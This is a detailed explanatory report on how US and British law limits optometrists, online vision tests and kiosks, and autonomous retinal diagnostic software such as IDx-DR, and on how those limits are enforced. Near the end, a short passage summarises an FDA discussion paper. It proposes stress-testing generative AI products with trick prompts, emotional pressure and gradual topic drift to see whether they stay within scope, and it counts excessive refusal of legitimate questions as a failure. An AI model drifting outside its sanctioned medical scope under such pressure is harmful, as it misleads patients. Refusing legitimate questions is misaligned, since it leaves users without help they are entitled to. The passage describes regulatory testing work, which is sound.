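Regulation 214 is also one of the few British rules that would clearly stop autonomous software. Patients can get a prescription-only medicine only with a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", and the regulation lists only human professionals. A system that renewed prescriptions by itself, as Utah has considered allowing, would be unlawful in Britain until ministers amended the list, which they could do by secondary legislation.

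Other treatment roles come from contracts. NHS bodies pay high-street optometrists to treat minor and urgent eye problems and to check patients after cataract surgery. The Opticians Act doesn't reserve any of this work, so the contracts don't lift a legal ban. They provide the money and set the conditions, which can include qualifications the law doesn't require. Wales, for example, uses optometrists with postgraduate training in glaucoma and retinal disease for some services. The Council doesn't accredit this training, so the NHS body paying for the service has to decide which courses to trust.

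An NHS contract controls only the work that the NHS pays for. If a commissioner turned down an optometrist because she lacked a glaucoma qualification, the Opticians Act would not stop her from offering the same service to private patients, though she would still have to meet the General Optical Council's standards. The Council noticed this gap and said that a private market could develop in England. An NHS body could set similar conditions for retinal software, such as a maximum error rate or a human check on a sample of results, but a company that sold only to private clinics could ignore them.

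In some English eye departments, optometrists with extra training perform laser procedures, including capsulotomy. The Opticians Act doesn't restrict lasers, so they need no authorisation under it. The hospital authorises them instead, and decides whom to train, whom to supervise and when someone may work alone. Optometrists must still keep within their competence. Some respondents in 2022 suggested that the Council should approve a qualification in therapeutic laser work, but it decided not to approve any further qualifications for the time being. The standard of training is therefore largely up to the hospital and the professional bodies.

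A prescribing qualification concerns medicines, so it doesn't determine who may use a laser. Medicines law is very important for injections into the eye, however. Optometrists can't prescribe injected medicines, even as independent prescribers, but they can give them on a doctor's directions, because regulation 214 allows this and doesn't specify the profession of the person giving the injection.

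### One clouded capsule in three places

The New Hampshire man whose sight turned hazy two years after cataract surgery needs a capsulotomy. An optometrist could make that diagnosis in New Hampshire, Tennessee or England, but the rules on who may then use the laser are quite different.

| Place | Who may diagnose | Who may treat | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Optometrist or physician | Ophthalmologist | The optometry law, which doesn't authorise lasers |
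| Tennessee | Optometrist or physician | Ophthalmologist; from 2028, also a certified optometrist | The 2026 act and the optometry board's certification rules |
| England | Optometrist or doctor, though the Opticians Act doesn't reserve diagnosis | Ophthalmologist, or an optometrist whom the hospital has authorised | The hospital's authorisation and professional standards |

The New Hampshire optometrist has to refer the patient. The Tennessee optometrist must also refer him until 2028, and after that she will need the board's certificate before she can treat him.

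An English high-street optometrist would normally refer him as well. The Opticians Act doesn't stop her from using a laser, but she probably has no laser, no training in using one and no contract to provide the treatment. At the hospital, another optometrist with the same registration might treat him.

The English optometrist's authority also depends on her job. If she moved to a hospital that let only doctors use its lasers, she would have to stop performing capsulotomies, although her skills and registration would be unchanged. An optometrist certified in Tennessee could keep performing them after moving to another practice in the state.

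## Online eye tests and the optometry laws that restrict them

Several US states have used eye-care law to restrict software that tests how well a person sees or works out what lens power they need. A doctor elsewhere uses the result to write a prescription for glasses or contact lenses. The software doesn't diagnose disease. The longest dispute was between South Carolina and Opternative, a Chicago company that renamed itself Visibly in 2018. It lasted more than nine years and ended in January 2026.

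### What an online vision test measures

Opternative's customers stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what they saw on it, by voice or on a phone. They had to be between 18 and 55, have had a lens prescription before and fill in a medical history form, according to the South Carolina Supreme Court's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. The test was free. For $35, the company sent the results to an optometrist or ophthalmologist licensed in the customer's state, who could write or refuse a prescription, usually within 24 hours.

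The software relied entirely on the customer's answers and did not measure the eye. According to the South Carolina Court of Common Pleas' *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant-Intervenor* (2024), in a full examination the examiner also inspects the front of the eye under magnification and the retina through a widened pupil, measures the pressure inside the eye, and checks side vision and how the eyes move together. For contact lenses, the examiner also measures the curve of the cornea and checks how the lens sits on it.

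The 55-year-old woman with diabetes would have been just young enough for Opternative's test. Unless the doctor refused to prescribe because of her medical history, she could have gotten new lenses without anyone looking at her retina. Opternative did warn customers that its test didn't assess eye health and advised them to get a full eye exam every year.

Kiosks in shops measure more than online tests do. Eyebot, the best-known kiosk, combines a digital eye chart, an instrument that measures the power of the customer's existing glasses, and an automatic refractor, which estimates the power of the eye from light reflected by the retina. Kiosk Marketplace reports that the test takes about 90 seconds and costs $25 at Walmart. None of these instruments replaces a retinal examination. A licensed doctor reviews the results remotely, so Eyebot could tell the trade publication Glance (2026) that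 its kiosk "does not deliver prescriptions".

### South Carolina's law and Opternative's lawsuit

The South Carolina Legislature's *Eye Care Consumer Protection* (2016) prohibits prescriptions for glasses or contact lenses that are based on refractive error alone or "generated by a kiosk". The act defines a kiosk broadly enough to include a phone app. An optometrist or physician who breaks the rule commits professional misconduct, but the act sets no separate penalty for the company that made the software.

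The state's optometrists had lobbied for the law. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, saying it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry", but the legislature overrode her veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. Opternative, which had offered its test in the state since 2014, then withdrew because local eye doctors would no longer prescribe from the results.

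The company, represented by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, sued under the state constitution in October 2016. It argued that the law denied equal protection by treating doctors who prescribed lenses remotely worse than doctors who prescribed anything else remotely. It also argued that the law violated due process because it did nothing for public health and only shielded optometrists from competition.

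The courts took almost six years to decide whether Opternative could sue. In January 2018 a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, meaning that the company hadn't shown an injury that entitled it to sue. Vision Monday's *SC judge dismisses Opternative lawsuit challenging state law on online eye tests* reports that she noted ophthalmologists could presumably decide for themselves whether to use the test. The court of appeals reversed the dismissal in 2021, and the state's supreme court agreed in 2022. Back in the lower court, Opternative lost on the merits in July 2024. The supreme court unanimously upheld the law on 21 January 2026.

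Both sides accepted rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, which requires a challenger to disprove every conceivable justification for a law. The South Carolina Supreme Court found enough justification in sworn statements from an optometry professor and a neuro-ophthalmologist, who described diseases that might go undiagnosed if people skipped in-person examinations. It acknowledged that the statements also contained support for the opposite conclusion. On equal protection, it reasoned that doctors who treat patients remotely often see them in photographs or on video, while Opternative's doctors never saw the customer's eyes.

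That last point would be much weaker against software such as IDx-DR, which works from photographs of the retina itself. The act wouldn't cover such a program anyway, because its definition of a kiosk includes only equipment designed to provide refractive data. Britain's Opticians Act has the same gap.

### What the FDA cleared

The supreme court's opinion misleadingly calls Opternative's test "FDA approved". The FDA never authorised the refraction test that the company sold in South Carolina. The agency told Opternative at a June 2016 meeting that the test needed a premarket submission, and in its *Warning Letter* (2017) it asked the company to stop distributing the test. The test was still available in more than 30 states in August 2019, when the FDA issued a recall and Visibly took it offline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Optometry telehealth platform no longer offering online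 vision tests following FDA recall*. South Carolina's law had removed the test from one state within months, while the federal process took three years.

In August 2022 the FDA cleared a much simpler product, the Visibly Digital Acuity Product. The clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *Visibly Digital Acuity Product* (2022), classes it as a visual acuity chart. People aged 22 to 40 can use it at home, and it reports whether the vision in each eye is consistent with normal sight. It doesn't calculate a lens power, and its result is meant to support an eye-care provider who also has the person's medical history and earlier prescriptions. In a study of 329 people, its results agreed with those from a standard clinic chart for about 76%.

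The company that set out to sell online refraction obtained federal clearance for an online eye chart. A chart can help a doctor confirm that a customer still sees well through her current glasses, but it can't determine the lens strength she needs if she doesn't. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *FDA approves online vision exam technology* describes a service for renewals only, in which the doctor renews a prescription only if the patient's vision hasn't changed.

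The clearance doesn't cover every version. An undated notice on Visibly's website describes two products that the company offered without FDA approval, under an enforcement policy relaxed during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a 2023 settlement, Visibly agreed to pay $500,000 to a group of states and to sell only products it could lawfully market. In *Settlement Prevents Visibly From Misrepresenting Effectiveness of Vision Tests*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General accuses the company of falsely claiming that its online tests were as accurate as in-person examinations.

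### Kiosks and other states' rules

States restrict remote eye tests in several ways. According to Vision Monday's *Ocular Telemedicine Flourishes Amid a Patchwork of State Regulations*, some set the minimum content of an eye examination, some regulate kiosks by name, and a few require an optometrist to supervise assistants on site. A rule on minimum content may allow a full remote examination but block a service that offers only refraction. Georgia went further in 2016 and required an in-person examination before any lens prescription.

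Nebraska allows kiosks under certain conditions. The Nebraska Legislature's *Eye care consumer protections approved* lists FDA approval, liability insurance and a display of the name and licence number of whoever will interpret the results. Nebraska also bars prescriptions based solely on information from a kiosk, and penalties run up to $10,000 per violation. The main rule in Arizona's new law, *Senate Bill 1023* (2026), requires an optometrist's eye examination to cover both eye health and vision, without mentioning machines. The law also lets optometrists make glasses prescriptions valid for up to two years.

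Eyebot has kept expanding under these rules. The eyewear retailer Quay began installing Eyebot's kiosks in selected stores in August 2026, and a licensed doctor approves each prescription, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Quay stores deploy Eyebot automated vision testing* (2026). The American Optometric Association has turned to device law. In its *Formal Complaint Regarding the Eyebot Vision Testing Device* (2026), it asks the FDA to decide whether three low-risk instruments become a higher-risk device when a company combines them for customers to operate alone. The association also disputes Eyebot's claim that a doctor screens the results for over 30 eye diseases, and mentions a user who received three different prescriptions from three tests.

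The evidence on accuracy is poor on both sides. The Association offers reports of individual cases and has an obvious interest in the outcome. Eyebot told Glance that in one of its studies the kiosk's prescriptions closely matched those from in-person examinations, but only after the company had calibrated the system with the study's data. If Eyebot measured the match on the same people, the result doesn't show how well the kiosk works for new customers.

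### Remote testing in the UK

British law restricts who may test sight but lets them choose their equipment. An optometrist may use an automatic refractor, a video link or AI. But she can't issue a glasses prescription until she has completed the health check, as Brooker (2026) explains for the General Optical Council in *Consulting on the testing of sight*. The 2026 proposals on delegating parts of the test would keep that rule.

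A British optometrist who prescribed glasses from Opternative's results alone would therefore break the law, even though the Opticians Act doesn't define a kiosk. The British rule suits improving technology better than South Carolina's does. If a future kiosk also photographed the retina and measured eye pressure, a British optometrist could count its results towards the health check, while a South Carolina optometrist might still face a ban on prescriptions "generated by a kiosk".

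In its 2023 review, the General Optical Council concluded that the Act had not held back technology or remote care. Of the 314 respondents to a question on this, 11% saw unnecessary barriers in the Act, 35% saw none and the rest weren't sure. The Council accepted that AI can blur who is accountable for a decision, and planned to deal with this in its professional standards. It also proposed to regulate every business that carries out restricted functions, online or on the high street. It recognised widespread concern about patient safety but called the evidence "weak".

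The Council has much less power over companies abroad. It can't compel a foreign defendant to attend a British court and would struggle to enforce a conviction. Its policy is to close complaints about overseas businesses or refer them elsewhere. The Association for Independent Optometrists and Dispensing Opticians warned in the review that nothing stops an unregulated person in another country from testing a British patient's sight by video.

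### Missed disease or protected trade

Supporters of these laws, like defenders of the combined British sight test, fear that people who can get glasses without a health check will learn of a disease later than they should. Opternative acknowledged this risk, according to the lower court's order. A badly fitting contact lens can also scar the cornea before the wearer notices any symptoms.

This argument is plausible, but the courts heard little about how often the harm occurs. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many online customers would otherwise have had a full examination and how many would have kept their old glasses. The second group loses nothing by taking a cheap online test. Walmart makes a similar point about access, citing studies that found more than a quarter of US counties have no optometrist or ophthalmologist. The American Optometric Association replies that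 Eyebot has put kiosks in counties that do have optometrists.

There is a case that the laws protect optometrists from competition. Optometrists lobbied for South Carolina's act, and their national association pressed the FDA for years to act against Opternative. The company's lawyers argued, in KevinMD's *Online eye exams spark legal battle over health care access* (2025), that South Carolina lets doctors prescribe nearly anything else remotely, including antibiotics. According to mHealthIntelligence, the Federal Trade Commission warned that a bill requiring in-person examinations for all lens prescriptions could force patients to have more expensive examinations than they need. The ophthalmologists' academy, whose members also prescribe glasses, is neutral on online tests and holds that an in-person examination isn't always medically necessary first.

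South Carolina's act also seems to go further than protecting health requires. It limits prescriptions to one year, while Nebraska's statute makes glasses prescriptions valid for at least two years unless the provider has a medical reason to shorten them. A narrower law could have let people renew prescriptions online after a recent full examination. One of the state's own experts described a similar exception in practice, saying that eye-care providers very rarely refract without an examination unless they have examined the patient within the past year.

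Both readings are probably right, because missed disease is a real risk and optometrists gain when the law requires people to visit them. The 2026 ruling doesn't settle how much weight each deserves, since a law can survive rational-basis review if it has one plausible health purpose, even if most of its supporters had a different purpose.

### The prescriber's signature

South Carolina drove Opternative out by threatening the licences of the doctors who signed the prescriptions, without regulating its software directly. Nobody in the state may dispense prescription glasses without an order from a licensed optometrist or physician, so without those doctors the company had nothing useful to sell, however accurately its software calculated lens power.

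A state can also act against the company, as Kentucky did with Warby Parker, an online glasses retailer. The attorney general alleged that the company broke the state's eye-care consumer law by letting 69 Kentuckians take its online vision test in 2021. Warby Parker agreed to a penalty of $138,000, or $2,000 per person, which could fall to $55,200, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Retailer Warby Parker penalized for letting Kentuckians take online vision test* (2024) and the American Optometric Association (2024). Kentucky's consumer protection office handled the case, so the state did not need to revoke an optometrist's licence.

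Diagnostic software depends less on a practitioner's signature than a vision test does. If a program finds no diabetic retinopathy, the patient can act on that result by waiting a year for her next eye exam, which requires no prescription. In the US, a licensed practitioner must still order the use of retinal diagnostic software, so a professional board can hold that practitioner responsible. If the FDA let people use such a program without a prescription, as it did with Visibly's eye chart, a board enforcing a law like South Carolina's would have no one to discipline. Kentucky's approach might still work, because the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to consumer protection in eye care* expressly regulates "artificial intelligence devices."

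## How regulators write the permitted task of diagnostic software

South Carolina restricted online eye tests by regulating the doctors who signed the prescriptions. The FDA restricts retinal diagnostic software through each product's authorisation, which specifies what the software may look for, in which patients, and with what equipment. IDx-DR's authorisation was the first of its kind, and those for later products repeat most of its wording.

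When IDx applied to the FDA in January 2018, no comparable device was on the market. IDx therefore used the De Novo process, in which the FDA authorises a product and creates a new device type, with rules for later products of that type. The FDA authorised the program, IDx-DR, 89 days later. Its decision, which Innolitics reproduces, states the permitted task in two sentences. Health care providers may use IDx-DR to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and they are to use it with the Topcon NW400 camera.

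### IDx-DR's indications, clause by clause

IDx-DR is indicated for adults already diagnosed with diabetes. The FDA counts anyone under 22 as a child when it reviews devices, and the IDx-DR trial enrolled nobody under that age, so a 20-year-old with type 1 diabetes is outside the indications. The label also warns against using the program to screen for diabetes itself.

IDx-DR's label limits it to patients who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. A patient with known retinopathy needs to find out whether it is getting worse, but IDx-DR reports only whether the disease is above one threshold. The 55-year-old woman who found road signs blurry met this condition when she arrived at the optometrist's, but would no longer meet it once she was diagnosed with retinopathy. Even before a diagnosis, her blurred vision meant she didn't quite fit the label, which describes a patient with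 stable vision and no visual symptoms.

The software is permitted to detect one level of disease, "more than mild" retinopathy. This starts at level 35 of the standard severity scale that expert graders use, and it also includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Mild retinopathy counts as negative, so a patient with a negative result may still have some damage, which an optometrist would probably have recorded.

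The program needs two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the fovea (the point of sharpest sight). The label includes an instruction to submit images only from the NW400 camera. Cameras differ in colour and sharpness, and IDx had tested its program only with that model. An optometrist, by contrast, doesn't need anyone's permission to read images from a different camera.

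The health care providers who use IDx-DR don't have to know much about eyes. The camera operators in its trial had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training, although the FDA allows sale of the product only by or on the order of a physician. The agency can be much stricter about users. In a March 2026 order on software that helps diagnose skin lesions, the FDA (2026) created a device type whose name restricts it to "physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer". That software adds to a physician's own diagnosis, so the physician has to be able to make one. IDx-DR's user doesn't interpret the photograph, so they probably wouldn't notice if the program got it wrong.

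IDx-DR can report only that it detected more than mild retinopathy, that it didn't, or that the images were too poor to analyse. These outputs are listed in the device description, not in the indications, and the label specifies an action for each. A poor-image result doesn't rule out disease. In the trial, 10 of the 38 participants with that result had more than mild retinopathy, about the same proportion as among the other participants.

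The label also includes instructions for physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. This makes the distinction between autonomous and assistive software slightly less clear, but the physician reviews a one-line result, not the photograph, so the review wouldn't catch a missed bleed.

The label also warns that IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes still need that check. The FDA's TPLC database, which follows each device type through its life on the market, lists one adverse event report for retinal diagnostic software, dated 2025 and coded for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The entry doesn't explain what happened, so it doesn't prove that a patient was harmed by relying on a negative result, which is the kind of harm the warning is meant to prevent.

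### What the special controls guard against

The FDA put the new device type in class II, for moderate-risk devices, and set six special controls that every product of the type must meet. It had identified three risks: a false positive could lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative could delay treatment, and an operator could fail to take usable photographs. The eCFR gives the controls in full under 21 CFR 886.1100.

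Makers must document how the software works, how they tested it, and what could go wrong, such as an incorrect patient report or a cyberattack. This requirement guards against failures in the program itself.

The maker must also provide clinical data gathered under realistic conditions, to show that the program works outside the laboratory. Besides sensitivity and specificity, the data must include predictive values, which are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. These depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If few of them have it, most of the positive results can be wrong even when the program has good sensitivity and specificity.

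The same control requires the maker to justify any assumption that a patient's two eyes are independent cases. A person with retinopathy in one eye is likely to have it in the other, so counting the 600 eyes of 300 people as 600 independent cases would make a study's results look more certain than they are.

Two controls require the maker to provide a training programme for the people who take the photographs and to test whether the training works. IDx's target was for beginners to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients.

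The maker must also write a protocol describing how big a software change must be before it could affect the product's safety or effectiveness. This stops a company from quietly replacing the program the FDA reviewed.

The last control requires the label to warn that the software doesn't look for other diseases, that its result is only a screening diagnosis and the patient needs follow-up, and that it doesn't treat anything. These warnings are meant to stop people from reading too much into a correct result.

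All six controls apply to the maker. The maker has to provide a training programme, for example, but the rule doesn't require clinics to use it to train their staff.

The rule is also much broader than IDx-DR's indications. It covers software that screens for "retinal diseases or conditions," so a program for another retinal disease could in principle fall under the same device type. Each product's own indications set the narrower limits.

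### Eight decisions on four products

A later product can reach the market through 510(k) clearance if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. This encourages companies to copy existing indications and change as little as possible, because they must explain every difference and often support it with new data.

Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven FDA decisions on this type of software up to 2024. The July 2026 clearance of iPredict-DR brings the total to eight decisions, covering four products.

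| Date | Product | Change in the indications |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | IDx-DR | The original wording |
| August 2020 | EyeArt | Adds a more severe disease level, uses Canon cameras, admits patients with an earlier diagnosis of mild retinopathy, and names primary care and eye care as settings |
| June 2021 and June 2022 | IDx-DR (updates) | Same disease level and camera |
| November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Same as IDx-DR |
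| June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | Adds the Topcon NW400, excludes patients with any earlier retinopathy diagnosis, and no longer names settings |
| April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Adds a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora |
| July 2026 | iPredict-DR | Same as IDx-DR, but with the iCare DRSPlus camera |

EyeArt's first clearance changed the permitted task the most. The software reports more-than-mild retinopathy and also "vision-threatening" disease, which helps a clinic decide how urgently a patient needs a specialist. According to the clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye, while IDx-DR gives one result for the patient.

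EyeArt's 2023 update shows how easy it is to miss a change in the permitted task. The 2020 indications covered patients with an earlier diagnosis of mild retinopathy, but the new ones don't. In the summary that the FDA (2023) published with its clearance letter, the company calls the added camera the main difference and doesn't explain why the group of eligible patients shrank. If a legislature barred optometrists from treating a group of patients, they would probably object.

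The only change to AEYE-DS has been its cameras. The FDA (2024) cleared it for the Aurora, a portable camera, after two studies in which beginners took the photographs. Some differences between products don't appear in the indications. For instance, AEYE-DS can work from one photograph of each eye, according to its 2022 clearance on Innolitics.

The FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, the newest and most conventional of the four products, on the basis that its intended use matches IDx-DR's. iHealthScreen, which makes iPredict-DR, expects users to train themselves in half an hour at most. After eight years, all four products still screen for one disease, in adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy.

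### Who has to obey the limits

Vermont's optometry law makes a good comparison with IDx-DR's indications because it too sets limits by patient and condition.

| | IDx-DR's indications | Vermont's optometry law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A health care provider, using the software's finding | A licensed optometrist |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis | Mostly unrestricted, but 16 or over for glaucoma care |
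| Conditions | More than mild diabetic retinopathy | Anomalies of the eye and visual system, including certain types of glaucoma |
| Permitted acts | Detecting the disease | Examining, diagnosing, prescribing suitable drugs, removing superficial foreign bodies |
| Equipment | One named camera | Mostly the optometrist's choice |
| Who can widen the limits | The FDA, when the maker applies | The legislature |
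| Who breaks the law by going beyond them | Chiefly the maker, if it markets the product for other uses | The optometrist |

The bottom row shows the main difference, which the FDA's clearance letters reflect. In its iPredict-DR letter, addressed to the company's chief executive, the FDA permits the company to market the device for the stated indications and reminds it to label the device truthfully, report adverse events and keep up its quality system. The letter imposes no requirements on the clinics that will use the device.

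If iHealthScreen advertised iPredict-DR for teenagers, it would be marketing the device for a use that the FDA hasn't cleared, and the agency could act against it. But a paediatrician who used it on a 16-year-old with type 1 diabetes would not break federal device law, because that law doesn't limit how practitioners use a lawfully marketed device. Such off-label use is common in medicine. Scope-of-practice law does restrict practitioners, so a New Hampshire optometrist can't use a laser for procedures that the state hasn't authorized.

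The case for off-label use is good in general but much weaker for autonomous software. Companies test the uses that are worth their money, and a doctor who knows the patient and the research may have sound reasons to go beyond those uses. But a family doctor who runs IDx-DR on a patient with known retinopathy usually can't judge the photograph herself, so her expertise doesn't make up for the absence of such patients from the company's trial.

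Software makers can enforce some of the limits themselves. A program could reject photographs from the wrong camera, or refuse to run if the date of birth shows the patient is too young. It would still have to rely on the clinic's answer about any earlier diagnosis.

States could go further and forbid anyone to rely on autonomous software outside its indications, which would turn those indications into something close to a scope of practice. States already restrict what practitioners do with lawful devices. But under such a ban, a clinic couldn't make even a sensible exception, such as screening a 21-year-old who has no other way to get an eye exam.

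### Decision support that isn't a device

Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. In the version of 29 January, the FDA (2026) lists four conditions, and a program must meet all of them:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
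- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

Retinal software counts as a device because it analyses medical images. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes pictures taken for non-medical purposes, so a program that looked for eye disease in holiday photographs would also be a device.

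Suppose an optometrist types into a program that her patient has type 2 diabetes and small bleeds in both retinas. The program compares her note with clinical guidelines, lists possible diagnoses and shows its reasons. It could well be exempt from regulation as a device. If she uploads the photograph and the program finds the bleeds, it is a device, even if it produces the same list. The guidance makes this distinction for radiology software, which may work from a radiologist's written findings but becomes a device when it analyses the scan. Its exempt examples include an eye-care program that ranks treatment options for a patient whose record already contains a glaucoma diagnosis.

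The FDA is fairly lenient about programs that give one specific diagnosis instead of a list. Such a program doesn't meet the conditions, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The agency is stricter about urgent decisions. A program that warns of sepsis remains a device because a clinician would have little time to check its reasoning.

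Professional law limits the use of exempt software, as device law does for IDx-DR, because a licensed person makes the decision and answers to a board for it. The guidance defines a health care professional as anyone who holds a licence, registration or certificate, whatever acts it covers. A program could therefore recommend to an optometrist a treatment that her state doesn't let her perform, and only the state's scope law would stop her from performing it.

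The exemption's weakness is that it depends on whether the software enables a review, not on whether the professional carries one out. The FDA recognises automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Software that a busy clinician always agrees with is autonomous in practice, but could still be exempt from device rules.

### Chatbots that patients consult directly

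A patient who asks a chatbot why her sight is blurry has no professional to review the answer. The exemption doesn't apply, because the FDA treats software that makes medical recommendations to patients or their carers as a device. General chatbots have nevertheless mostly stayed outside device regulation.

A product counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 (McCarty, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*), and says in its marketing that the product isn't a tool for diagnosis or symptom screening. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a disclaimer isn't enough to escape regulation, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges people routinely ask its original model about their health.

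That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The FDA can look beyond a company's claims to how it designs and distributes a product. But under the agency's rules, a company isn't considered to intend another use for its cleared device merely because it knows doctors are using it that way. OpenAI could argue that the same should apply to patients using chatbots. Device law is even less likely to cover the underlying model, since an FDA paper on AI mental health products says foundation models, the general models on which companies build products, "may not themselves be medical devices".

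The FDA has started to consider how it might write a permitted task for products like these. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the agency's approach, though Innolitics sells regulatory advice to the makers of such devices. The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It would not treat an instruction as less directive because the words "talk to your doctor" were added.

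The paper also suggests testing whether a product stays within its scope. Testers would try to get it to leave that scope with trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes the subject. The product would also fail if it refused too many legitimate questions. IDx-DR needs no such test because it can give only three answers. A general model can discuss glaucoma, chest pain and insulin in the same conversation, so a sentence in its indications would restrict very little unless the maker could show that the product stays within them. However, the paper proposes no change in policy.

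It isn't clear whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that it doesn't appear to have done so, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision and which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath, so the disagreement may be over what counts as a generative AI device. UpDoc's design limits a general model to a narrow task by leaving it few decisions to make.

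### Intended purpose in the UK

British device law also starts from a product's intended purpose, which the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. Software with a medical purpose is a medical device, and its purpose helps determine its risk class. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but an independent body must assess devices in the higher classes.

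Makers of diagnostic software have a reason to describe its purpose carefully, because the description can affect its risk class. In Great Britain, the rules put software in class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis of a "vital physiological process", and it is debatable whether a retinal photograph shows one. A company that described its program as a way to sort photographs for human graders would have a better case for class I than one that claimed to diagnose retinopathy. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has planned for several years to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU rules, which already put most diagnostic software in class IIa or above.

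As in the US, the intended purpose mainly restricts the manufacturer. A British clinician may use a device outside that purpose, but takes on more of the responsibility if something goes wrong.

The Opticians Act doesn't reserve the reading of retinal images for anyone, so no professional restriction stops software from doing it in Britain. A private British clinic could therefore photograph a patient's retinas and give her the software's result without employing an optometrist or a doctor to read the images, as long as the product met device law for that purpose. An American clinic could do almost the same with IDx-DR, but it would need a physician's order to obtain the program.

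## Proof of competence for people and for software

Licensing boards assume that a person's skill carries over to related tasks, so a newly licensed optometrist may diagnose eye diseases that never came up in her examinations. Device regulators don't assume this about software, so the maker of a retinal program may need new evidence just to support another camera.

### How an optometrist qualifies

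The Accreditation Council on Optometric Education approves American optometry schools. Students learn optics, anatomy, pharmacology and eye disease, and examine patients under supervision before they graduate. The National Board of Examiners in Optometry runs the national examination. The first part tests scientific knowledge, and the second uses written cases to test diagnosis and treatment. In the third, candidates examine actors playing patients and demonstrate practical skills.

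British students also take courses, approved by the General Optical Council, that combine academic study with supervised work on patients. To prescribe independently, a registered optometrist takes a further course, with a clinical placement under an experienced prescriber.

Laser certification adds little direct proof of competence. An optometrist who harmed one patient in five would still have a 64% chance of completing Vermont's two supervised treatments with a given laser without harming anyone. The state is relying on the rest of her training. She has already spent years examining eyes through a microscope, and she has learned the anatomy behind the lens capsule and what the complications look like.

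Written examinations rely on the same kind of inference. They can cover only a sample of what an optometrist will meet at work. A candidate who correctly explains the bleeding in a photograph of a diabetic retina will probably also recognise a detached retina, because the same courses taught her both and she reasons about them in much the same way. Examiners' long experience with people supports this assumption. But a good examinee can still be a careless clinician, which is one reason for also requiring supervised practice.

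The people who grade photographs for England's diabetic screening programme are a closer comparison with software because they do the same narrow task. Under the *Diabetic eye screening diploma for health screeners rules of combination*, a trainee must complete at least 200 supervised gradings and three monthly test sets before grading unsupervised. The local clinical lead must still judge whether each trainee is competent. If the 200 patients resembled those in London's screening data, only about 24 would need referral or closer monitoring. That is too few to distinguish reliably between a grader who misses 5% of such cases and one who misses 15%, so the clinical lead's judgement matters a good deal.

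### How software qualifies

Software makers prove competence by measuring it directly. They run the program on a defined group of patients and compare its answers with a reference standard, the result researchers treat as correct. This gives the program's sensitivity and specificity for the disease being tested in that group.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the IDx-DR trial, which set the pattern for later trials. IDx-DR's developer enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the US, some of them because their poorly controlled blood sugar made retinopathy more likely. Expert graders at a separate reading centre set the reference standard using wider photographs than the software had, along with scans of the retina's layers, so they could see disease that the software's own images might not show.

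The trial had set targets in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. According to the FDA's 2018 decision, 819 participants had results the researchers could compare. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. With only 198 diseased participants, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%.

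The trial included 198 patients with retinopathy, and no licensing board tests an optometrist on that many patients with one disease. It therefore gives much better evidence about retinopathy than an optometrist's licensing examinations do, but no evidence about anything else. It is also eight years old and tested only one program, so it can't show a buyer which of the many products now on sale is best.

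### Eight systems on the same patients

The best comparison is a London study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, in which Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on the same photographs. The Lancet Digital Health published it on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Health's *AI testing platform removes commercial bias for NHS use* (2025). The NHS and two charities paid for the study, and the research team had no commercial interest in any of the systems.

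The researchers invited 25 companies whose products had, or might soon have, European certification as class IIa medical devices. They sent two invitations and allowed 15 months for companies to submit software. Eight took part, and the other 17 included Google and the makers of IDx-DR and iPredict. EyeArt was the only product tested of the four that the FDA has authorised for autonomous use, and the version tested was newer than the one the FDA cleared in 2023. Companies that expected poor results may have stayed away, as Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge, so the eight could well be better than the market as a whole.

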